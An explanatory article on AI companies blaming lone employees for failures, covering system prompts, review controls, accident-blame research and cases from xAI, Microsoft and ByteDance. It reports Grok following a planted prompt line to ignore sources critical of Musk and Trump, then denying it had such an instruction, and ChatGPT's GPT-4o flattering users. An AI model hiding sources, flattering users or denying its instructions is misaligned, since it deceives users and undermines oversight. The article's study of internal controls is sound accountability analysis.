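# Blaming individual employees or unauthorized changes for AI safety lapses

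## Who can change a chatbot's instructions, and what is supposed to stop them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes blame a public failure on an employee who, they say, changed something without permission, skipped a review or made a mistake. The best-known examples come from xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, which gave such explanations in February and May 2025 for the behaviour of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In both cases xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, a short text. By 2026 Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had also cited human error for failures of their own. Outsiders find such statements hard to judge because each is partly a claim about the company's internal controls, the rules and technical barriers that prevent, detect or reverse wrong actions by its own people.

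### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of written instructions from the developer that a chatbot reads before every conversation. It can set a tone, rule out topics or name sources to distrust, and it takes priority over what the user types. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, so the chatbot should refuse a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi.

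Training changes the model itself, the very large set of numbers that turns a question into an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Developers take a base model and tune it on examples of good answers, then score many more of its own answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. The result goes through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. Editing the system prompt changes none of those numbers. It changes the text that every conversation starts from, so one new line can reach millions of people as fast as the company's servers can pick it up.

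In April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the model. It edited the prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

It is hard to predict how much a given line of instructions will change a chatbot's behavior. An experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Opus models gave biased answers. Adding the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, compared with using no system prompt. Asking for an unbiased answer in the user's message had little effect on Opus 4.7. The position of the text also matters. *Position is Power* (2025) found that, in every model tested, demographic details produced more biased descriptions of people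 when placed in the system prompt than in the user's message.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in April 2026 to cap the length of its answers. A colleague who only proofread the line would have had no reason to object to it. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong, but a broader set of tests, which Anthropic ran after users complained, showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic removed the line four days after release.

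### From draft to live product

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines two kinds of internal control in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*. A preventive control, such as a lock, works before an unwanted event. A detective control, such as a burglar alarm, discovers the event afterwards and corrects it in time. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and warns that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. It also regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. The standards bind federal agencies and no AI company has to follow them, but the same terms are useful for describing AI companies' controls.

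Suppose an engineer worries that their company's chatbot might spread rumours that cause bank runs. The engineer drafts one new line for the system prompt: "Do not repeat claims that a bank is in financial trouble."

To put the draft into use, the engineer needs write access, meaning an account that can edit the file containing the live chatbot's prompt. Limiting the number of these accounts is a crude preventive control because it restricts who can change the prompt but not what they write.

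Code review is another preventive control, in which a colleague reads and approves a change before it goes live. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Google engineers, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues insist that review be mandatory, because someone with bad intentions will opt out of a voluntary one. They add that a reviewer who does not understand the change is only rubber-stamping it. They also note that engineers who would never release unreviewed code "might not think twice" about changing a configuration, the settings that steer how a program behaves. A system prompt is much like a configuration, because it is text that looks harmless and can be changed without rebuilding any software.

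A company can require approval for changes through a written policy or through software that blocks unapproved changes. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, offers the second option. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can set the number of approvals a change needs, and the system then blocks any change with fewer. By default, administrators are exempt from the restriction unless the company turns on a setting that includes them. Another optional setting guards against an engineer getting one wording approved and then substituting another. A company can therefore say that it enforces review even though its administrators are exempt.

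Approval in the code repository also achieves little if an engineer can put a new prompt straight onto the live servers. Google prevents this with a check at release called *Binary Authorization for Borg*. As the company described it in May 2024, the system by default blocks any job whose code and configuration haven't been reviewed, even if the person starting it has the authority to deploy it. Anyone who uses the emergency override must give a reason, and the system logs the release and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google allows looser rules for services without sensitive data and considers review before release a poor fit for some work, including trial-and-error development of machine learning code, so some changes may still fall outside these controls.

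Auditors routinely check whether written rules work in practice. GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026) is part of a manual that has them examine a control's design (whether it could do the job), its implementation (whether it exists and is switched on) and its operating effectiveness (whether people applied it consistently and at the times that mattered). A policy that every prompt change needs a second reader may pass on design and fail on the other two. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, similarly described rules without enforcement as "suggestions" in 2026.

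Staged release means giving a change to staff first, then to a small share of users, and widening the group only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces two outages in November and December 2025 to configuration changes that spread through the company's network in seconds, while its software releases had to pass monitored stages. Cloudflare has since put most of its internal configuration changes through stages as well, with automatic reversal. The first few users still get a bad version, but staged release can detect the problem there and prevent it from reaching everyone else. *The Pulse*, a software newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, fairly objects that staging every configuration change takes a lot of engineering and slows down smaller companies that may not need it. That objection is much weaker against requiring a second approval, which takes a colleague a few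 minutes for a one-line prompt edit.

Logging is a detective control that records who changed what, when, and with whose approval. It doesn't prevent a bad edit, but it lets the company trace a strange answer back to one, and the log later becomes the best evidence for or against the company's explanation. Monitoring, also a detective control, means watching the chatbot's answers and users' complaints for signs of trouble. It can be slow. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, while Anthropic's staff at first struggled to tell complaints about Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback. Rollback corrects a detected problem by restoring an earlier version. For a prompt, this can be as simple as pasting back the old text.

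All of these controls can run as designed and still miss a problem. A separate bug in Claude Code got past several human and automated code reviews. OpenAI released the new GPT-4o because users in its trial had liked it, even though some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Neither company blamed an individual, and doing so would have been odd, since the decisions had followed each company's own procedures.

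### What blaming one person implies

Explanations that blame an individual take four forms, which companies often combine. One is that an employee acted alone. Fortune (2025) quoted xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the February change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

A company may also say that the change was unauthorized. In May 2025, xAI used the term "unauthorized modification" for a change to Grok's prompt made without the approval that its rules required. "Unauthorized" may mean that the person lacked permission under the rules, or that the person lacked the technical access to make the change and got in some other way. If a company means only that the person broke the rules, its systems accepted the change like any other.

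A company may also report a process bypass, meaning that somebody skipped one of its own review steps. In the same May statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI conceded that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". This indicates that a review step existed, but not whether software enforced it or people were merely expected to follow it.

The remaining form is the human error explanation, in which a mistake by a staff member or contractor, rather than the AI system or the company's procedures, caused the failure. This is mainly a claim about the person's state of mind, which has limited bearing on the controls. Spradlin and colleagues treat a well-meaning engineer who releases unreviewed changes and an attacker using a stolen account as equal threats, since the same barrier should stop both.

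If one person did cause the failure, as these statements claim, that person had access to the live system, and either no second person's approval was required or the person could override the requirement. Nothing caught the change before the public did. According to VentureBeat, Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked in February 2025 whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. These conclusions about a company's controls are not certain. Two employees could collude to get around an approval requirement, and GAO accepts that separation of duties cannot entirely prevent this, but then the company would be wrong to blame one employee. Monitoring may also have been working properly, with users noticing the change a few minutes sooner.

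In the earlier example of the engineer and the banks, the new line goes live at 11:40 pm on a chatbot that holds half a million conversations an hour. Overnight a real bank fails, and the chatbot will not tell anyone. By 7:40 am, when screenshots reach the news, the chatbot has held about four million conversations under the new prompt. The company announces that an employee made an unauthorized change without the required review.

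At least three quite different companies could truthfully make that announcement. At the first, the review requirement is a sentence on an internal web page, and any of forty engineers could have made the same change at any time. At the second, software enforces approval, but this engineer is an administrator and nobody turned on the setting that applies the rule to administrators. At the third, software enforces approval at the moment of release, and the engineer used the emergency override, giving "urgent" as the reason. The security team received an alert, but nobody read it until morning. I would call the first company's position close to indefensible, while the third had a real barrier, a record of who bypassed it and one narrow failure to fix. Staged release would have helped all three. If only one user in a hundred had received the new prompt during those eight hours, about 40,000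 conversations would have been affected.

If a colleague had clicked "approve" after ten seconds, the company's announcement would be false. Two people would have been involved, and the change would have passed a review in which nobody checked it.

Whether a true announcement that a lone employee changed the chatbot's instructions helps the company depends on the accusation. It is a defence, possibly a complete one, against the suspicion that management ordered the chatbot to conceal bank failures, but it is also an admission to customers and regulators that the company did not fully control what its product told people. The defence is weaker after a first incident, because the company then knows about the gap in its controls, and a second lone employee is mostly evidence that it left the gap open. Newsday pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had blamed its staff before. Accident researchers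 were studying how far naming a person explains a failure long before chatbots existed.

### What an outsider can check

To test such an explanation, an outsider first needs to know who made the change. The person's name is seldom necessary, and there are decent reasons to withhold it. Their role and level of access matter much more, because a new contractor who can edit the live prompt single-handedly points to a different weakness than a senior administrator who can. In May 2025, xAI did not identify the employee, WSVN reported.

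The exact wording and time of a change are the easiest details to verify. In February 2025, users found the offending line in Grok's prompt themselves because xAI had left the prompt visible. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the programmer Willison (2025) compared ChatGPT's prompt before and after OpenAI's April fix, using copies that another user had got the chatbot to reveal. Most developers keep their prompts secret, and Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can serve legitimate purposes, such as keeping people from finding ways around safety rules. Even when a company publishes its prompt, readers have to trust that the live product uses it.

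A company's explanation is more useful if it also identifies the control that failed. A statement such as "someone circumvented our review" is nearly impossible to check, but "an administrator released the change without approval, because our approval setting exempted administrators" identifies a fault that can be fixed. Promised fixes can also reveal what was missing. When xAI promised in May 2025 to make sure that employees could not modify the prompt without review, it implied that they could until then.

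What happened to the person blamed is the hardest detail to interpret. Dismissal fits a deliberate breach. The lack of a penalty fits an honest mistake, but it fits a change that somebody senior wanted equally well. Companies rarely have to tell the public how they discipline staff, so their silence is weak evidence either way. But it does keep the person best placed to contradict the company's account out of reach.

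## What was known before 2025 about blaming one person for a failure

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), the dominoes were a person's social background, a fault in the person such as forgetfulness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. An investigator who uses this model will nearly always trace an accident to a person, because nearly all the dominoes concern people. The review adds that the choice of accident model affects what an investigation finds, and that people can underestimate this effect.

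### Errors and defences

The best-known alternative to blaming one person came from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His article for doctors in the British Medical Journal, *Human error* (2000), contrasted a person approach with a system approach. People who take the person approach trace an accident to somebody's carelessness or poor motivation, so they retrain, discipline or shame people, or write another procedure. Those who take the system approach expect people to make mistakes even in the best organisations, and they ask why the defences failed.

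According to Reason, managers like the person approach because blaming an individual is more emotionally satisfying than blaming an institution, it separates the bad act from the organisation's responsibility, and it was legally convenient, at least in Britain. He was writing about hospitals, but none of these attractions is unique to them.

James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes or violations by the people closest to the harm, from latent conditions, which are older weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, procedure writers and top managers. Latent conditions,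 such as an understaffed shift or an alarm that staff no longer trust, can go unnoticed for years.

In the earlier example of the chatbot and the banks, the engineer's edit at 11:40 pm is the active failure. The latent condition at one company is that its software exempted administrators from approval, and at another that nobody was reading the security team's alerts overnight. Reason thought that managers can rarely foresee what form an active failure will take, but can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong. A company that announces only the edit therefore leaves out the latent condition, which it could have fixed in advance.

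The evidence in his article is thin given its influence. It cites a 1997 article on aircraft maintenance, where investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. He also observed that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. So when a company blames a second lone employee for a lapse, that is evidence that the company itself is at fault.

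Reason's models of good practice were nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which ran dangerous operations with few accidents. Their staff treated a failure as a sign of what could go wrong elsewhere and looked for ways to reform the whole system instead of making local repairs. By that standard, requiring approval for everyone, including administrators, is a better response than dismissing the engineer.

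The Swiss cheese model became almost too popular. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), the safety expert Ronald Westrum recalls a conference at which six speakers in a row showed the diagram. The same paper notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. But someone who wants to get round a review looks for a hole in it instead of waiting for holes to line up by chance. Reason did count violations among active failures, citing Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Even so, a company that blames a wilful employee needs to be able to point to a barrier that did not rely on that employee's goodwill.

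### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person blamed had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame for its failure. Press coverage and the structure of the system can cause this without anyone planning it.

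Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two night-shift maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes were useless because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

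Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times reported on its front page that human error was the main cause. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to ending the explanation there. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe had given trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The presidential commission described systemic problems, yet its report still stated that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The public mostly remembered the operators.

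Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber relied on a safety driver to keep watching the system, even when bored, and to take over in an emergency. Federal accident investigators found that she was looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for assessing risks inadequately and overseeing its drivers weakly. A prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

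An employee who edits a live chatbot's instructions fits Elish's description less well than these operators do, because the employee chose the words and deployed them. Still, somebody else decided that one account could change the instructions for every user. The comparison is closest when a company discusses the edit at length but never mentions that decision.

### When the individual is at fault

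Reason accepted that a few unsafe acts are egregious, and wrote that an organisation needs a "just culture", a shared understanding of where blameless conduct ends and blameworthy conduct begins. In a 1997 book, he recommended finding that line by imagining someone else with the same training in the same position and asking whether they might well have done the same thing. If so, blaming the individual explains little. An engineer who pastes the wrong version of a prompt late at night probably passes this test, but one who slips in a line recommending shares they own does not.

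The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" so much to heart that clinicians could ignore simple and proven rules, such as washing their hands, without consequence. They proposed penalties, including a temporary loss of the right to treat patients, provided that the hospital had first made the rule workable and checked fairly who was following it. A similar condition applies when a company cites its own review rule against an employee, because the rule is a sound basis for blame only if the company also enforced it at other times.

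A no-blame rule can also protect people who deserve blame. If an inquiry blames only "culture" or "process", it leaves out the manager who demanded the shortcut as well as the junior employee who took it. So an explanation that names nobody needs as much checking as one that names a single culprit. In the Volkswagen affair, prosecutors eventually held both the company and particular people responsible, and several of those people were senior to the ones the company had first blamed.

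### Volkswagen's software engineers

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days and said he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part.

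Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, testified under oath to a US House subcommittee on 8 October. He said that the company had not decided to cheat, and that "a couple of software engineers" had put the code in for whatever reason. Chris Collins, a Republican congressman from New York, answered that either the entire organisation was incompetent or people at the highest levels were complicit in a cover-up.

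Collins had identified a problem with Horn's claim that a few engineers were to blame. If Horn was right, they put illegal software into cars for most of a decade at one of the world's largest carmakers, and no supervisor, tester or certification specialist noticed. His defence therefore implied that the company's internal controls had failed badly.

In January 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice, and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The company admitted that the scheme dated from 2006, when supervisors in the engine development department realised that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American emissions limits and would sell. They had engineers write software to cheat the emissions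 test. As the authorities investigated, about 40 employees destroyed documents. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent compliance monitor for three years, which makes sense only if the company's controls were at fault as well as its people.

Some software engineers were guilty, including James Liang, who had worked on the cheating software and received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, received seven years. Prosecutors charged Winterkorn in 2018, alleging that subordinates had told him of the cheating before it became public, which he denied. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison. Winterkorn's trial there began in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

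Horn may well have believed what he said. He headed the American sales organisation, the software came from Germany, and he was speaking three weeks after the scandal broke. Anyone judging an early statement like his should be wary, because an honest executive who repeats what head office has told him can be badly wrong and still sound sincere. Criminal investigators, who could compel evidence, took about 15 months to produce a better account.

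A company can be responsible for a failure even if it is accurate in saying that nobody ordered it. A 2015 Fortune commentary on Volkswagen gave the example of the supermarket chain Food Lion, which ABC News accused in the 1990s of selling rotten meat and cleaning old fish with bleach. The commentator wrote that nobody at the company had told staff to do this, and nobody had to, because employees knew the company wanted to be number one and worked out for themselves how to cut corners. Food Lion fought ABC in court and won, because the person with the hidden camera had lied about previous employment, so the example is imperfect. Staff could still plausibly cut corners this way without orders, so "no one approved this" clears a company of much less than it seems to.

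The public seems to care about corporate culture too. Guckian, Chapman and colleagues (2017) studied reactions to the Volkswagen scandal in *"A few bad apples" or "rotten to the core"* and found that perceptions of corporate culture drove people's engagement with the brand afterward. These perceptions had an influence separate from how close a person was to the affair.

### When blaming an employee persuades

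Marketing researchers have tested whether this kind of explanation persuades the public, which is separate from whether it is true. *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive* (Antonetti and Baghi, 2019) reports four experiments in which a company blamed an employee or a supplier. Under the right conditions, people thought better of the company's ethics when it blamed someone than when it apologized or stayed silent, and this made them less inclined to speak badly of it.

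Blaming one person works only if a credible third party identifies who was responsible and the company gives vivid, detailed information about the culprit. Blame also backfired when people doubted the company's honesty, because they saw the message as manipulation. To create that doubt, Antonetti and Baghi had some participants first read about a semiconductor firm that boasted of rising profits until auditors found that it had made the figures up. Others read about a new Volkswagen design.

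Their later paper, *Who can afford to blame?* (2024), includes an experiment on blaming an employee. The two researchers recruited 608 Americans online and showed them a news report about corruption by a single senior buyer at SportNow, an invented sports retailer. Half the participants had first read that SportNow gave to charity and supported local sport, and the other half that it was aggressive towards small shops and cared little for its staff. SportNow then either apologised, or blamed the buyer and refused any responsibility.

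For the charitable retailer, blaming the buyer worked better than apologising. Its ethics score averaged 4.17 after blame and 3.68 after an apology, an effect size (d) of 0.32. (d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations; researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Participants' intention to criticise the company to others averaged 3.34 after blame and 4.12 after an apology, an effect of 0.48. For the harsh retailer, the choice of message made almost no difference. Its ethics score was 2.11 either way, and the intention to criticise it was 5.10 after blame and 5.09 after an apology.

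These are moderate effects on what people say they would do after reading about an imaginary shop, and the design favored the company because the news report had already established that the buyer was guilty. Antonetti and Baghi did this on purpose. They avoid the word "scapegoating" because it suggests an innocent target, and they consider blaming someone who wasn't responsible unethical and likely to backfire. The experiment therefore shows how readers respond to an accurate accusation that the press has confirmed, whereas Horn's listeners in Congress had no such confirmation.

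Participants rated how far the company had tried to shift blame on a seven-point scale. Even the apology scored 5.05, against 6.21 for the message that blamed the buyer, so many people apparently saw some blame-shifting in both. The study did not test a message explaining which of SportNow's own controls had let a buyer take bribes, so we can't tell from it whether that would have worked better than either.

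The same paper suggests that the effect of blaming others depends on a company's size, although its evidence comes from companies that blamed a supplier. In an experiment with 422 people, a large chocolate company that blamed a supplier for child labour scored 2.82 for ethics, compared with 3.55 for one that apologised (d = 0.48). A small artisan firm did slightly better by blaming. In another experiment with 503 people, willingness to buy from a large company with no known charitable record averaged 3.01 after blame and 4.41 after an apology, an effect of 0.80. When the company had a charitable record, blaming did modestly better than apologising, except among people who were very concerned about the crisis. Applying these results to employees is guesswork, but blaming them might do more harm, since a company hires and trains its staff and supervises them far more closely than it does a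 supplier.

The seniority of the person blamed also matters. In *Managing the aftermath*, Moisio, Capelli and Sabadie (2021) found across three studies that blaming somebody else reduced people's sense that the firm was responsible, and did so better than denial, apology, justification or silence. But blaming a regular employee or a small partner firm could backfire and make people want to speak badly of the company. People seemed to respond better when the blame fell on the top management of a large firm. The senior buyer at SportNow ranks between a regular employee and top management, which may partly explain why the tactic worked there.

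Arthur Jago of the University of Washington Tacoma and his colleagues, however, found that blaming individuals helps companies more generally. They surveyed more than 700 adults in six countries about acts such as tax evasion and pollution, and people judged companies more harshly than individuals for the same conduct. The Public Affairs Council's *Scapegoating Pays?* (2020) summarised the study as showing that people had less desire to punish a company once individuals inside it took the blame, even when the company itself blamed them. The researchers concluded that companies have some incentive to spend their resources on "blaming individual actors as opposed to addressing their root causes".

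The findings do not quite agree, probably because the studies gave participants different information about the culprit and the company. Blaming an unnamed junior employee whom nobody outside the company has identified is about the weakest case in this literature, since the statement lacks both the detail and the independent confirmation that Antonetti and Baghi found necessary. It may still reduce the wish to punish, if Jago's result holds. The experiments also measure only first reactions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a newspaper or a prosecutor contradicts the company a year later.

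The person blamed may also speak out. Roulet and Pichler (2020) consider scapegoating and whistleblowing together in their theory of the "blame game" that follows an accusation of misconduct. An early failure of AI safety procedure became public when an employee took the story to the press.

### Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that OpenAI staff believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. As he understood it, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to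 stop a wider release.

Microsoft's story changed. In February 2023, when Bing's public chatbot was alarming users and sometimes called itself Sydney, a spokeswoman told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. After Kokotajlo spoke out, another spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. In 2025, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reported that one of OpenAI's directors had heard about the breach from an employee just after an hours-long board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

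Microsoft did not blame a rogue employee or name anyone who had bypassed the process. It eventually confirmed only that a test had taken place without the board's approval. It did not say whether somebody forgot the board, thought a small test did not count, or decided to go ahead regardless, and each of those would call for a different fix. In any case, Microsoft could evidently put the model in front of users without the board's consent, so getting approval was a rule that people were expected to follow, with no technical barrier to enforce it.

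The first denial may have been an honest mistake by a press office that asked the wrong team. Even so, it would show that Microsoft could not quickly establish which model it had shown to the public. Outsiders could not have corrected the denial by themselves, because users in India could see that the chatbot was rude but not which model was behind it. The correction depended on an insider, Kokotajlo, who had risked a large part of his savings by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company after he left.

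### ByteDance and the intern

In October 2024, users on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the training of a large AI model. They put the damage at more than 8,000 chips' worth of work and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. It called the figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. The company had dismissed him in August and told his university and industry bodies.

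In November Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. According to an internal notice that reached the press, he had tampered with code in June and July out of resentment over how the team allocated its computing resources. By then the press had identified him as a postgraduate student at Peking University.

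Making an accusation this specific is risky if it is false, because the student can answer it, colleagues know whether the dates fit, and a court can ask for the logs. A company that says "an employee did it" and gives no role, motive or consequence runs none of these risks, whether or not the statement is true. This is a reason, though a limited one, to believe ByteDance's account more than one that blames an unnamed employee. A company of that size can easily afford a lawsuit that could ruin a student, and ByteDance may have wanted mainly to deter others. It had also kept the matter from the public for two months and spoke only when the rumours had become worse than the facts it was prepared to admit.

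If the accusation is true, the student fails Reason's test, since another intern in his place would not have wrecked colleagues' work out of resentment. But his guilt would not show that the company's controls were adequate. By the company's own dates, an intern interfered with other people's training runs for weeks. Either nobody had to approve the code he changed or the approval was ineffective, and the monitoring was slow to distinguish sabotage from the ordinary failures of a large training run. ByteDance's public statement covered his conduct and the size of the loss but did not explain how an intern had been able to do it.

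## February 2025: xAI blames a new employee for a change to Grok

xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in the third week of February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Some of its first answers embarrassed him. Users who asked who deserved the death penalty got Donald Trump's name, and in some cases Musk's. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added a line to the system prompt to keep Grok off the subject and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause.

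Mowshowitz (2025) noted in *Grok Grok* that this line was in the prompt on 21 February but not on the 20th, and that it failed if a user varied the question slightly. So by that weekend xAI had already responded to one embarrassing answer by adding a sentence to the prompt. Grok was still naming Musk when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

### How users found the instruction

On Sunday 23 February, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's instructions, which included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which the Latin Times reproduced, the line appeared in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, so it would have applied to the web pages and posts that Grok fetched before answering. Grok could therefore have ignored a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, mentioned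 by eWeek, which found at least 87 posts by Musk promoting election claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading.

Users found the line in two ways. Some asked Grok to print its instructions. Others switched on its "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning before the answer, and saw Grok refer to the restriction there, as MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) describes. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, because it can be made up. But here several users obtained the same wording, and Babuschkin then confirmed it.

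The instruction did not work well. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) quotes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for biggest disinformation spreader.

Babuschkin told users the same Sunday that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. For Futurism's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, Al-Sibai asked Grok the same question and had it list its instructions. The line was no longer among them, and Grok named Musk again, with caveats. Jones, writing for Euronews on 3 March, got the answer "Elon Musk" without caveats. Asked whether it had ever received such an instruction, Grok first denied it and then called the episode "a blip", so its own account is weak evidence without a second source.

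The removal is therefore well supported, but the press accounts don't give the time the line went live. Grok 3 was less than a week old, so the exposure was short. The quick reversal shows only how fast xAI reacted to a public complaint. Nobody outside the company could tell how many answers the line had affected or whether anyone inside had noticed it first.

### What Babuschkin said

xAI issued no formal report. Babuschkin gave his explanation in a series of replies on X, and the company did not immediately answer questions from Fortune or Euronews. The explanation has several parts, which excuse different people and don't fit together perfectly.

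Babuschkin said that the employee meant well. "They saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help," eWeek quoted him as writing, and he added that "people make mistakes". By his account, the employee wasn't committing sabotage, but did think that hiding unfavourable sources about xAI's owner would help. The line was meant to do roughly what it did, and the mistake, if Babuschkin was right, was misjudging what xAI wanted.

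Reason's test for blame was whether another employee in the same position would have done the same, and it is hard to say confidently that they wouldn't have. A few days earlier, xAI had responded to a viral embarrassment by adding a line to Grok's prompt. An employee who responded to a second one the same way was following a recent example, although steering Grok away from death sentences is much easier to defend than protecting the boss from criticism. Mowshowitz argued that the employee had absorbed the company's culture just fine, and called the behaviour "anticipatory compliance", meaning that staff do what they think an executive wants before anyone orders it.

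Babuschkin also said that the employee pushed the change without seeking confirmation from anyone at the company (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Elsewhere he wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first. These statements move responsibility away from him and every other manager. But by his account, xAI relied on employees to ask voluntarily before making such a change, instead of having a control to prevent it.

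According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, a detail most coverage left out. The Decoder likewise reported that it had slipped through the review of a larger update. If so, the employee did not really act alone, because at least one colleague had the line in front of them, or should have, and let it through. The two claims can both be true if the employee put the sentence into the larger update without drawing attention to it and the reviewers approved the update without reading every line. That would be a different weakness from having no review, and xAI could have fixed it by requiring separate approval for prompt edits, since reviewers can easily overlook a sentence of plain English among many lines of code.

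The claim about the employee's background drew the most attention. Babuschkin wrote that the person was "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", followed by a grimacing emoji. Musk had been feuding for years with OpenAI, a competitor, so the remark placed part of the blame outside xAI. The explanation is strange because having worked at OpenAI doesn't make someone more likely to shield Musk from criticism. If anything, one would guess the reverse. Babuschkin had himself worked at OpenAI before he helped found xAI, and Musk was one of OpenAI's cofounders.

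Even if the employee's unfamiliarity with xAI was the real cause, it makes the company's controls look worse. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was hiring people who did not yet understand its culture and letting them push a new system prompt on their own. Controls should account for new hires. He also repeated AI policy writer Dean Ball's question about what would have happened if someone had found an instruction in an OpenAI prompt not to criticise Sam Altman or Joe Biden. Mowshowitz doubted that people would have accepted an explanation that blamed a former Google employee who was still settling in.

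The culture at xAI is in some dispute. Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values" in a post quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025). Jones noted that a few days after the incident, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and staff interviews, that xAI was training Grok to promote right-wing beliefs and suppress "woke" ones. Correcting what a company sees as political bias is very different from hiding criticism of its owner, but a new employee who knew about the first could easily have misjudged its limits.

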